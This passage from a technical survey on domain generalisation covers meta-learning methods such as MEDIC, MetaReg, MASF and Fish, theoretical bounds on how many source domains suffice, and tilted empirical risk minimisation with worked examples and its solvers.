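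Lee and colleagues describe a related method, DACS, for organisations that each hold one domain and cannot share their images. DACS changes the mean and spread of each feature channel, which carry much of an image's style, to make the restyled features as different as possible from the originals. A second loss compares how uncertain two recognition models are about the restyled image, to keep it realistic. Lee and colleagues point out that this restyling starts from one local domain and alters only simple statistics, so it may not reproduce background clutter or the effects of a particular camera.

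The simplest way to simulate shifts from a single source is to apply hand-chosen augmentations, such as random crops, colour changes or erased patches. This assumes that the changes do not affect the label, but Lee and colleagues note that erasing random patches may remove the clothing patterns or accessories that identify a person. The simulated shift must also resemble the real one. Training on greyed photographs would help prepare a model for sketches, but a developer would choose to do this only if they already suspected that the target might lack colour.

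### Splits by class as well as domain

A target can also contain classes that no source has. In *open-set* domain generalisation, the model must label images of known classes in a new domain and reject images of unknown ones. A common design gives each known class its own yes-or-no classifier and rejects an image that none of them accepts. Each classifier is trained on few positive examples and a wide variety of negative ones, so its boundary tends to lie too close to the positives. It may then reject images of its own class in a new domain.

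Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, address this with a method called MEDIC, which splits the data by domain and class at once. Suppose one domain is photographs and the other cartoons, and divide the classes into animals and objects. The meta-train side could then hold photographs of animals and cartoons of objects, and the meta-test side photographs of objects and cartoons of animals. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the losses on the two groups of photographs, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ those on the matching groups of cartoons. The objective is

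$$\min_\theta \; F_1(\theta) + G_2(\theta) + \beta\big[F_2(\theta') + G_1(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\big(F_1'(\theta) + G_2'(\theta)\big).$$

The Taylor expansion used for MLDG now produces a reward for four dot products:

$$F_1'\cdot F_2' \;+\; F_1'\cdot G_1' \;+\; G_2'\cdot F_2' \;+\; G_2'\cdot G_1'.$$

Each pair differs in either domain or class, but not both. The method therefore encourages agreement between photographs and cartoons of animals, as MLDG would, and also between animals and objects within the photographs. It simulates new combinations of class and domain but never an unknown class, because both sides of the split, together with their labels, cover every known class. It relies on better-balanced boundaries to leave room for unknown classes.

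MEDIC++, the general version, divides the data into more groups and takes several successive steps, each on a few groups. It then moves the original parameters towards the end point, as Reptile does. The standard setting has three domain groups and three class groups, which make nine tasks. Each of the three steps uses three tasks. An adaptive variant puts easily confused classes in different steps.

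Wang and colleagues tested this on PACS with six known classes and one unknown. Their main measure, OSCR, is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images the model accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it wrongly accepts. It therefore does not depend on a choice of rejection threshold. The table shows mean results over the four targets for versions that all use the yes-or-no classifiers.

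| Training method | Accuracy on known classes (%) | OSCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| ERM, equal sampling of domains and classes | 89.5 | 82.2 |
| Reptile, random splits | 88.3 | 81.8 |
| Reptile, splits by domain | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Reptile, splits by class | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| Reptile, splits by domain and class | 91.1 | 84.7 |
| The same, confusable classes in different steps | 91.1 | 85.2 |

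MEDIC++ improved on ERM by 3.7 points in accuracy and 4.2 points in OSCR. Equal sampling alone accounts for more than half of the accuracy gain but only 1.2 points of the OSCR gain. The confidence scores support Wang and colleagues' explanation of the rest. On sketches, the ERM model's yes-or-no classifiers averaged 75.6% confidence on positives and 84.3% on negatives, while those of MEDIC++ averaged about 85% on both.

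The results for splits by domain fit poorly with the resemblance premise. If the gain came from practising a shift between domains, splitting by domain should have beaten splitting at random. With Reptile, the two scored within 0.2 points of each other on both measures. With MAML, splitting by domain was worse than splitting at random, by 1.1 points of accuracy and 1.4 of OSCR, and splitting by class alone was worse still. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise, and there was only one unknown class. But the gain on PACS came from combining the two kinds of split, and splitting by domain alone produced no detectable gain in these tests.

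The class splits also allow MEDIC++ to train on one source domain, where MLDG and Fish reduce to ordinary training. On PACS with a single source, ERM averaged 59.0% accuracy on the known classes and an OSCR of 50.2%. CrossMatch, an earlier method for this setting, reached 62.1% and 54.0%, and MEDIC++ reached 72.2% and 64.2%. The gains from MEDIC++ are large, even though it simulates no shift between domains here. The comparison has no ERM run with equal sampling, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from gradient matching.

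### How many source domains are enough

A PACS model learns from three source domains, and four or five are common on other benchmarks. Three domains can be split into meta-train and meta-test sets in only six ways, and four domains in 14. Training can repeat these splits thousands of times with fresh batches, but the repetitions add no information about what an unseen domain might look like.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, calculate how many domains a learner needs. Like Blanchard and colleagues, they assume a distribution over domains, $\mu$. They also assume that one predictor in the class of candidates does reasonably well on every domain, but nothing more about how the domains are related. The number of domains needed depends on how freely a candidate can succeed on some domains and fail on others.

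To measure this freedom, fix an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\kappa$. The candidates *shatter* a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, some candidate $h_E$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_E) < \tau - \kappa \;\text{ for every } D \in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \;\text{ for every } D \in S\setminus E.$$

The *domain shattering dimension* $s$ is the size of the largest set that the candidates can shatter. It is modelled on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way.

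This example has only two domains, photographs and sketches, and four candidate rules with the following made-up errors. The threshold is 0.3 and the margin is 0.1, so a rule succeeds on a domain if its error is below 0.2 and fails if it is above 0.3.

| Rule relies on | Error on photographs | Error on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Texture | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Line thickness | 0.4 | 0.1 |
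| Background | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four combinations of success and failure occur, so the rules shatter the pair and $s = 2$. A learner who knows only that a rule works on photographs cannot tell whether it works on sketches. If the texture rule is removed, every rule that works on photographs also works on sketches, so the pair is no longer shattered and $s$ falls to 1. Photographs alone are then enough to find a good rule.

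The main bound applies to a learner that picks the candidate $\hat h$ with the lowest worst-domain error on the sources. Suppose the learner can estimate each error to within $\varepsilon$, and some candidate has an error of at most $\tau - \kappa - 2\varepsilon$ on every domain. With $m$ source domains, the following then holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\Pr_{D\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) > \tau\big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{s\,\log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

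The left side is the share of all domains on which the predictor fails. Limiting this share is more demanding than limiting the average error, since a predictor with an average error of 0.25 may fail completely on a quarter of the domains. Pooled training can miss this goal even with unlimited data. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one candidate has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has no error on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

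The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give an exact number of source domains needed. If the constant were 1, with natural logarithms, $s = 1$ and 95% confidence, four source domains would give a bound of about 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 385 source domains to guarantee that failures occur on at most a tenth of domains.

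Calculating an easy case directly gives a smaller number of source domains, but still far more than four. Suppose there are two candidates, one that succeeds on every domain and one that fails on a tenth of them. The probability that four source domains all miss that tenth is $0.9^4$, or 66%, in which case the sources don't rule out the bad candidate. Bringing this probability below 5% takes 29 source domains.

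No training method can remove the dependence on $s$, because Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound on the failure rate of order $(s + \log(1/\delta))/m$ that applies to every algorithm, including meta-learning. They take $s$ shattered domains and give each one a counterpart with partly reversed labels, so that no predictor does well on both. A coin toss for each pair decides which of the two exists. The candidate predictors shatter the original domains, so whatever the outcome of the tosses, one of them does well on every domain that exists, and the assumption of a universally good predictor holds. But the tosses are independent, so the learner can only guess on pairs it has not seen. The construction may add a few domains to the original family, and it uses a slightly stricter threshold than the upper bound, so the two bounds do not match exactly.

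The best defence of training with three or four domains is that these bounds concern unfavourable cases. If every domain is close enough to one central domain, $s$ is at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues note that a single domain can then suffice. Pretraining may also help by biasing a network towards rules that have worked on a much wider range of images. But nobody knows $s$ for a real network. It is at most of order $V\log(1/\kappa)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, which is enormous for large networks. Dwork and colleagues say that $s$, like the VC dimension, is generally difficult to compute, so a developer with four source domains has no practical way to check whether it is small.

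### Overfitting to the simulated splits

Even with suitable and plentiful domains, success on a meta-test domain has to carry over to the target. For any domain $d$ and any candidate $h$,

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_d(h) + \sup_{g}\,\big|R_T(g) - R_d(g)\big|,$$

where $g$ ranges over all candidates. The last term is one of the standard distances between domains. Dwork and colleagues use a milder version that counts only candidates with low error on at least one of the two domains, since a learner will not choose the others. In either version the distance involves the target's labels, so the developer cannot calculate it.

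The first term is also less reliable than it looks, because the meta-test domain is not really unseen. MLDG uses its labels to update the parameters, and the same domain soon appears on the meta-train side. Li and colleagues ran 45,000 iterations on PACS with three source domains, holding out one at a time, so each domain was on the meta-test side about 15,000 times. After that many repetitions, the meta-test loss is in effect another training loss. A model might learn to recognise giraffes by colour, which carries over well among photographs, paintings and cartoons, and so do well on every split but fail on sketches.

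A large network may also fit all the source images almost perfectly. The gradients of the two losses then shrink towards zero, and so does their dot product. As a result, the simulated shift hardly affects training, even if the features would fail on a new domain. Validation images from the source domains do not reveal the problem, because the network was trained on those domains.

One way to reduce overfitting to the simulated splits is to keep a source domain out of them and use it only to decide when to stop training. With three sources, this leaves only one for meta-training and one for meta-testing. Another way is to let the meta-test loss change only a small part of the model. Lee and colleagues describe MetaBIN, a person re-identification method that combines batch and instance normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales features using statistics of the whole batch and tends to preserve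 domain-specific cues. Instance normalisation uses each image's own statistics, which removes style but can also remove details that identify a person. MetaBIN learns one weight per feature channel to mix the two, guided by the meta-test domains. These weights are far fewer than the network's parameters, which limits how closely they can fit the quirks of a few splits.

### A learned regulariser or loss

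MetaReg, by Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), also restricts what the held-out domains can influence. It learns a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training loss that favours some parameter values over others. The network consists of shared feature layers $\psi$ and, during this phase, a separate classifier $\theta_a$ for each source domain $a$. The regulariser is a weighted sum of the absolute values of the classifier's parameters, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(\theta) = \sum_j \phi_j |\theta_j|$. Starting from $\theta_a$, the learner takes several gradient steps on domain $a$ with the penalty included and arrives at $\hat\theta_a(\phi)$. It then adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the loss of this classifier on another domain $b$:

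$$\min_\phi \; \sum_{a \ne b} L_b\big(\psi, \hat\theta_a(\phi)\big).$$

Finally, the developer freezes $\phi$ and trains a new classifier on the pooled source data with the penalty $\mathcal{R}_\phi$.

In MLDG, the meta-test gradient acts on every parameter throughout training, whereas in MetaReg the held-out loss affects the final model only through $\phi$, a fixed set of penalties. This should make MetaReg less prone to overfitting to individual splits, but it also assumes that the classifier weights that hinder transfer between one pair of domains hinder it between others, including the target. The penalties do not act on the feature layers, so they cannot correct features that already lack the useful information.

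Feature-Critic, by Li, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), does reach the features. It learns an auxiliary loss $h_\omega$, itself a small network, that scores features without looking at the labels. The learner first takes an ordinary step on the meta-train domains to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, then a further step that lowers $h_\omega$, to $\theta_{\text{new}}$. It trains the critic by comparing the meta-test loss $G$ before and after the further step:

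$$\min_\omega \; \tanh\big(G(\theta_{\text{new}}) - G(\theta_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\nabla_\theta h_\omega(\theta).$$

The critic's training objective therefore counts only improvement beyond what the ordinary step achieved, which MLDG does not measure separately. The feature layers are then trained on the ordinary loss and the critic's loss together. This assumes that transferable features can be recognised without labels, from patterns that look the same in new domains.

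Because the critic does not need labels as input, the domains no longer have to share the same classes. The resulting features can be used for a target domain with entirely new classes, but this requires fitting a new classifier on labelled target examples, which goes beyond domain generalisation.

### Constraints on the feature space

MASF, by Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019), keeps MLDG's inner step on the ordinary task loss and changes what it measures afterwards. Instead of asking for a low classification loss on the meta-test domains, it asks for features with a particular structure. The objective is

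$$\min_{\theta,\,\varphi} \; F(\theta) + \beta_1 L_{\text{global}}(\theta') + \beta_2 L_{\text{local}}(\theta', \varphi), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha F'(\theta).$$

The global term compares how the model relates classes to one another in different domains. For each class $c$ in domain $i$, the model averages the features and turns the average into a softened probability distribution over classes, $p_c^i$. For a meta-train domain $i$, a meta-test domain $j$ and $C$ classes, the loss is

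$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_c^i \,\|\, p_c^j) + \mathrm{KL}(p_c^j \,\|\, p_c^i)\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the model finds horses somewhat similar to dogs in photographs, it should find them similar to the same degree in cartoons. The local term works on individual images. A small additional network with parameters $\varphi$ maps their features to a space in which images of the same class should lie close together and those of different classes far apart, whatever their domains.

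MASF assumes that the relations between classes are stable across domains and that preserving them will help on the target. These assumptions replace the idea that a low meta-test classification loss is the right sign of progress. They are reasonable for PACS, where a horse resembles a dog more than it does a guitar in any style. They are less reasonable if the relations change between domains, for example if two diseases look alike under one hospital's scanner but not under another's. Both loss terms still need class labels on the meta-test domains, so the method can still overfit to the splits.

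### Gradient matching without a held-out domain

Fish does away with the meta-test domain. Shi and colleagues write the reward for gradient alignment into the objective itself, which for $m$ source domains is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} R_i'(\theta)\cdot R_j'(\theta).$$

Fish approximates this without second derivatives by taking the successive small steps described earlier. It weights every pair of domains equally and gives no domain a special role, so the argument for it doesn't use the premise about success on held-out domains. It assumes instead that a model whose source gradients agree has learned something that will also hold in the target. The cow and camel example is as much a counterexample to this assumption as it is to MLDG, because the source gradients all agree on using the ground as a cue.

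An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that accuracy can fall as more pairs of gradients are matched. With nine tasks split by domain and class, a single step on all of them matches no pairs, three steps of three tasks match 27, and nine steps of one task match all 36. On PACS, known-class accuracy was 88.6% with one step, 91.1% with three and 86.6% with nine, and OSCR followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to batch normalisation, because a step on one class rescales the features by that class's own statistics, which makes different classes look alike. They argue that splits by domain alone do not have this problem, so the result does not count against Fish directly.

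Some methods match gradients in a sense that has little to do with domains. Anjum, Stockman and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduce DGS-MAML, which combines MAML with *sharpness-aware minimisation*. The latter lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters, so as to find flat regions where small changes matter little. At both levels of MAML, DGS-MAML minimises

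$$L(\theta) + L\!\left(\theta + \Big(\frac{\rho}{\lVert L'(\theta)\rVert} - \alpha\Big)L'(\theta)\right).$$

The displacement in DGS-MAML has the same form as in the modified MLDG of Qin and colleagues. Let $L_\rho(\theta)$ be the loss after only the uphill part of the displacement, which has length $\rho$. To first order in $\alpha$, the objective is $L + L_\rho - \alpha\, L'\cdot L_\rho'$. Minimising it favours agreement between the gradients of the plain and perturbed losses on the same data, whereas MLDG and Fish compare gradients from different domains. DGS-MAML thus replaces the assumption that differences among source domains are informative with the assumption that flatness helps with new tasks.

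Anjum and colleagues report improvements on few-shot tests such as MiniImagenet and Omniglot, which measure adaptation to new classes, not generalisation to an unseen domain. On MiniImagenet with five classes and one example of each, DGS-MAML reached 46.7%, against 44.6% for their own run of MAML. With five examples of each, the figures were 63.6% and 57.3%. The DGS-MAML scores are for the value of $\alpha$ that gave the best result, which was 2.0 with one example and 0.01 with five. Their MAML baseline is also weak. Finn and colleagues reported 48.7% for MAML with one example per class, which is higher than the DGS-MAML score.

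## The tilted objective and its properties

Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) changes only how the training losses combine into a single number, with no simulated shifts or trial steps. ERM averages the losses, so a model with low losses on photographs and very high losses on sketches can score as well as one with moderate losses on both. TERM gives high losses more or less weight, depending on a number called the *tilt*, $t$. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind PACS and MLDG) proposed it as a general extension of ERM. The paper's experiments concern wrong labels, rare classes and uneven performance across groups, not unseen domains.

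### Definition and limits

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ out of $n$. For any $t$ other than zero, the tilted objective is

$$\tilde R(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{e^{t\ell_1(\theta)} + \dots + e^{t\ell_n(\theta)}}{n}.$$

The exponential stretches the differences between losses before averaging, and taking the logarithm and dividing by $t$ returns the result to the scale of the losses. For example, if every loss equals 0.5, the objective is 0.5 whatever the tilt.

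For positive $t$, the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times that term, so

$$\max_i \ell_i - \frac{\log n}{t} \;\le\; \tilde R(t;\theta) \;\le\; \max_i \ell_i.$$

As $t$ grows, the gap closes and the objective approaches the maximum loss. By the same argument with the signs reversed, it approaches the minimum loss as $t \to -\infty$. Near zero, a series expansion gives

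$$\tilde R(t;\theta) \approx \text{mean}(\ell) + \frac{t}{2}\,\text{var}(\ell),$$

so the limit at $t = 0$ is the ordinary average, and a small positive tilt adds a penalty on the variance of the losses.

Three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 have an average loss of 0.60 and a variance of 0.14. With $t = 2$ the objective is about 0.74, which matches the approximation. With $t = 10$ it is 0.99, and with $t = -2$ it is 0.48.

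The effect of a given value of $t$ depends on the scale of the losses, because only the product of the two enters the exponential. Multiplying every loss by ten changes the weighting in the same way as multiplying $t$ by ten. A tilt of 2 is therefore mild for losses that differ by 0.1 and severe for losses that differ by 5.

A low tilted loss also limits how many examples can have a high loss. For $t > 0$, every example with a loss of at least $c$ contributes at least $e^{tc}$ to the sum, so the share of such examples is at most $e^{-t(c - \tilde R)}$. In the example with $t = 2$, the bound implies that at most 49% of the losses are 1.1 or more, and the true share is a third. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) uses a tighter version of this bound to relate TERM to objectives that minimise a chosen quantile of the losses, such as the median.

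### Older uses of the same formula

Statisticians have long used *exponential tilting* to turn one distribution into another by multiplying its density by $e^{tx}$ and rescaling. To estimate the probability of a rare event, for instance, they sample from a tilted distribution in which the event is common and then correct for the tilt. Proofs that a random quantity is rarely far from its mean often use the same exponential.

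In control theory, Howard and Matheson applied the formula to sequences of decisions in 1972, for a decision-maker who cares about the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Writers on risk call the version with an expectation in place of the sample average the *entropic risk*. Also in 1972, Kort and Bertsekas used the formula in optimisation to smooth a maximum. The maximum of several losses has a kink wherever a different loss becomes the largest, which is awkward for gradient methods. If the losses are smooth, the tilted objective has no kinks at any finite $t$. In machine learning, a 2013 method for robust regression amounts to TERM with a squared loss and a negative tilt. The main contribution of Li, Beirami and colleagues was to study the whole range of $t$ as one general tool.

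Some methods for adapting to a known target are also called exponential tilting. They give each source example a weight of the form $e^{\beta\cdot s(x,y)}$, where $s$ is a set of features, and fit $\beta$ so that the weighted source data resemble data from the target. These methods give more weight to examples that are typical of the target, whereas TERM with a positive tilt gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly. TERM's weights need no target data, so of the two approaches only TERM can be used for domain generalisation.

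### The gradient

Differentiating the objective with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde R(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{\sum_i t\,e^{t\ell_i}\,\nabla\ell_i}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{t\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j(\theta)}}.$$

A step on the tilted objective is thus an ordinary gradient step in which each example $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, with the weights summing to one. The ratio of the weights of examples $i$ and $j$ is $e^{t(\ell_i - \ell_j)}$, so adding a constant to all the losses leaves the weights unchanged. The weights for the three example losses are as follows.

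| Tilt | Objective | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weight on loss 0.5 | Weight on loss 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0 (ERM) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 |

The tilted weights change at every training step, unlike weights that a developer fixes in advance, for example to compensate for a small class. As the model learns an example, that example loses weight if the tilt is positive and gains weight if it is negative. With a negative tilt, an example that the model gets badly wrong early on may never gain enough weight for the model to learn it.

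### How the solution changes with the tilt

Let $\theta(t)$ be the parameters that minimise the tilted objective with tilt $t$. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) state that as $t$ increases from zero, the maximum and variance of the training losses at $\theta(t)$ do not increase, and their average does not decrease. A higher tilt would then trade average performance for more even training losses.

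The theorems apply to *generalised linear models*, for which they require a loss of the form

$$\ell(x;\theta) = A(\theta) - \theta^\top T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is a fixed summary of the example and $A$ is a convex function whose curvature stays between two positive constants. The summaries must vary in every direction of the parameter space, the tilted objective must have a minimum, and no single $\theta$ may make the gradients of all the examples vanish at once. Li, Beirami and colleagues mention squared loss and logistic loss as typical cases. They note that deep networks fall outside the theory.

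For example, suppose a model must summarise the numbers 0, 1 and 5 by a single number $\theta$, with squared loss.

| Tilt | Best $\theta$ | Average loss | Maximum loss | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 9.00 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 4.77 | 7.21 | 5.2 |
| $\to \infty$ | 2.50 | 4.92 | 6.25 | 3.6 |

ERM gives the mean, whereas an unlimited tilt gives the midpoint between the two extremes, which lowers the highest loss by almost a third and raises the average loss by about 5%.

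The theorems are less secure when there are several parameters, because their proofs need $v^\top A B C v$ to be positive, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive definite matrices. This holds when the matrices are single positive numbers, but with larger matrices the expression can be negative. The 2023 paper also proves a narrower theorem, which shows that a small increase from a given $t$ lowers the variance of the losses when that variance is computed with the tilted weights for that $t$. At $t = 0$ those weights are equal, so a small positive tilt lowers the ordinary variance. The theorem does not show that the ordinary variance keeps falling as $t$ grows.

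Weaker statements hold for every model, deep networks included, provided that training finds the global minimum. No tilt can give a lower average training loss than ERM, because ERM minimises it. And the inequality for the maximum loss implies that

$$\max_i \ell_i(\theta(t)) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_i \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\log n}{t}.$$

The maximum loss of the tilted solution is therefore at most $(\log n)/t$ above the smallest achievable maximum, but it need not decrease monotonically as $t$ increases.

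The assumption that rules out vanishing gradients matters for large networks. If some setting of the parameters brings every training loss to zero, that setting minimises the tilted objective for every $t \ge 0$. The tilt then doesn't affect which settings are optimal, though it can still affect which of them training reaches. Its effect also fades as training proceeds. Once all the losses are below 0.01, a tilt of $t = 2$ gives any example at most about 2% more weight than another.

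All these results concern losses on the training examples. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) studies what it calls the *tilted generalisation error*, the gap between the tilted training loss and the ordinary expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. This gap does not generally vanish with more data, because the tilted loss approaches the entropic risk, which for positive $t$ is higher than the expected loss unless all losses are equal. A positive tilt therefore makes the training loss a pessimistic estimate of average performance, even without overfitting or a change of domain.

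### Tilting samples, domains or both

The losses in the formula can belong to single examples or to whole groups. *Sample-level* tilting applies the exponential to every example and ignores the domain labels. *Domain-level* tilting first averages the losses within each domain and then tilts the averages. Li, Beirami and colleagues combine the two in one objective. With $n_d$ examples in domain $d$, it is

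$$\tilde J(t,\tau;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\sum_{d=1}^{m}\frac{n_d}{n}\,e^{t\tilde R_d(\tau;\theta)}\right), \qquad \tilde R_d(\tau;\theta) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} e^{\tau\,\ell_i^d(\theta)}\right).$$

The inner tilt $\tau$ acts on the examples within a domain and the outer tilt $t$ acts on the domains. Setting $\tau = t$ gives sample-level tilting, and letting $\tau$ go to zero gives domain-level tilting. In the gradient, the weight of an example is the weight of its domain multiplied by its weight within the domain. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* uses classes, devices or annotators as the groups in its experiments, but the formula is the same for domains.

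Suppose the training data consist of four photographs and four sketches. Three photographs each have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.1, while every sketch has a loss of 0.7. The photographs have an average loss of 0.6, slightly less than the sketches. The table shows each group's share of the gradient weight.

| Objective | High-loss photograph | Other three photographs | Four sketches |
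|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Sample-level, $t = 2$ | 77.0% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Domain-level, $t = 2$ | 11.3% | 33.8% | 55.0% |
| Two-level, $t = 2$, $\tau = -2$ | 0.2% | 28.4% | 71.5% |

Under sample-level tilting, one unusual photograph outweighs all the other images together, and the sketches count for much less than under ERM. Domain-level tilting moves weight towards the sketches. The two-level version with a negative inner tilt gives the unusual photograph almost no weight, which lowers the loss for the photographs as a group and gives the sketches still more weight. This version is probably the best of the four objectives if the unusual photograph has a wrong label, but sample-level tilting may be better if it is the only example of an animal photographed at night.

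The factor $n_d/n$ gives larger domains more weight, as in ERM. When photographs are the target in PACS, the sources include 3,929 sketches and 2,048 paintings. With a domain-level tilt of 1, these two domains have equal weight only when the average loss is 0.65 higher on the paintings than on the sketches. Replacing $n_d/n$ with $1/m$ gives all source domains equal weight before tilting.

The tilt needed to approximate the highest loss also grows with the number of losses. With three equally weighted domains, $t = 11$ guarantees that the objective is within 0.1 of the worst-domain loss. At the sample level, a tilt of about 87 is needed to guarantee that the objective is within 0.1 of the highest loss among the 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons.

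### Solving the tilted problem

The batch solver computes the losses and gradients of all the examples, converts the losses into weights, and takes a step along the weighted gradient. For two-level tilting, it first computes a tilted loss and gradient within each domain, then weights the domains. Each step takes about as much computation as a full gradient step of ERM. However, the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to $t$, so a high tilt requires smaller steps and therefore more of them.

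The normalisation causes a problem when networks train on small batches, as most do, because the average of the batches' tilted losses is not the tilted loss of the whole dataset. Small batches weaken a positive tilt. For the three example losses and $t = 2$, the average is 0.60 with batches of one, 0.70 over all possible batches of two, and 0.74 with the full set.

The stochastic solver of Li, Beirami and colleagues corrects for this with a running estimate $\hat R$ of the tilted loss on the full dataset. At each step it takes the following actions:

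1. Draw a batch $B$ and compute its losses, their gradients and its tilted loss $\tilde R_B$.
2. Update the estimate to $\hat R \leftarrow \frac{1}{t}\log\big((1-\lambda)\,e^{t\hat R} + \lambda\, e^{t\tilde R_B}\big)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.
3. Weight each gradient in the batch by $e^{t(\ell_i - \hat R)}$, average the results, and take a step.

An example with a high loss keeps its large weight even if the rest of its batch also has high losses, because its loss is compared with the estimate rather than with the batch. The convergence proofs use two independent batches per step, one for the gradient and one for the estimate. Li, Beirami and colleagues found that using one batch for both worked about as well in practice.

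The two-level version keeps an estimate $\hat R_d$ for every domain. It chooses a domain with probability proportional to $n_d\,e^{t\hat R_d}$, draws a batch from it, and weights the examples by $e^{\tau(\ell_i - \hat R_d)}$. All the estimates start at zero, the value for a perfect fit, so at a high tilt the solver might keep sampling the first domain it drew. Li, Beirami and colleagues also suggest drawing a batch from every domain and weighting the gradients, which is simpler when there are few source domains, as is usual in domain generalisation.

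The theoretical guarantee for the stochastic solver is poor at high tilts. For strongly convex losses, its error bound contains the factor $e^{2t(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min})}$, which is $e^{100}$ if the losses span a range of 1 and $t = 50$. In the experiments, however, convergence did not slow exponentially as $t$ rose, and the solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM in all the cases studied.

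With a negative tilt, the objective can have several local minima even when every loss is convex. For the numbers 0, 1 and 5 with $t = -1$, it has one minimum near 0.5 and another near 5. A solver that starts at 4 moves to the one near 5 and treats 0 and 1 as outliers. To avoid this, Li, Beirami and colleagues start from the ERM solution and lower $t$ gradually from zero.

### Tilting one example at a time

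With a single example, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the tilted loss is just the ordinary loss. A learner that receives its data one example at a time and minimises the tilted loss of each would therefore be doing ERM. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoid this by dropping the logarithm:

$$\frac{1}{t}\,e^{t\ell_i(\theta)}, \qquad \text{with gradient } e^{t\ell_i(\theta)}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

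Averaged over a fixed dataset, the online objective has the same minimiser as the original because the logarithm is increasing, but the two give steps of different sizes. The stochastic solver with a running estimate also works with batches of one, the case its convergence theorems cover. Its weights are the online weights divided by $e^{t\hat R}$. The online version stores one fewer number but loses the normalisation that limits the size of the weights.

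Yıldırım and colleagues fitted a line to a stream of synthetic points, 90% of which lay around one line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. Measured from the lower line, a typical outlier has a squared loss of 16, so its weight is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, at $t = 0.5$ and about 0.0003 at $t = -0.5$. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the positive tilt and 0.01 for the negative one. With the negative tilt, the fitted line settled close to the lower line. ERM was less accurate and less stable, and the positive tilt pulled the line towards the outliers.

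### What a high loss means

A positive tilt is appropriate when high losses come from examples the model still has to learn, and a negative tilt when they come from errors in the data. The loss alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. In PACS, for example, a badly misclassified image might be a giraffe in an unusual pose or a horse mislabelled as a giraffe.

Yıldırım and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a second synthetic task, in which 10% of the points again come from a different line but the goal is now to detect them. With $t = 0.2$ the classifier found more of these points than ERM did and raised more false alarms. With $t = -0.2$ it raised fewer false alarms and missed about half of the rare points. The minority was noise in the regression task and the target in this one only because the experimenters decided so. Yıldırım and colleagues leave an automatic choice of the tilt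 to future work.

Negative tilting can work very well when the errors are random. Li, Beirami and colleagues replaced some of the target values in a drug-discovery dataset with random numbers and measured the error on clean test data. With 80% of the values replaced, the error was 1.68 for $t = -2$, compared with 4.74 for ERM and 1.04 for a model trained on only the clean examples. They also gave random labels to 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained with $t = -2$ reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ERM and 82.0% for training on only the clean images. The clean examples share a pattern and the corrupted ones do not, so the model can fit the pattern and discount the rest. If the corrupted points form a pattern of their own, a model trained with negative tilt can fit that pattern instead, as happened in synthetic tests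 with 40% and 80% structured noise.

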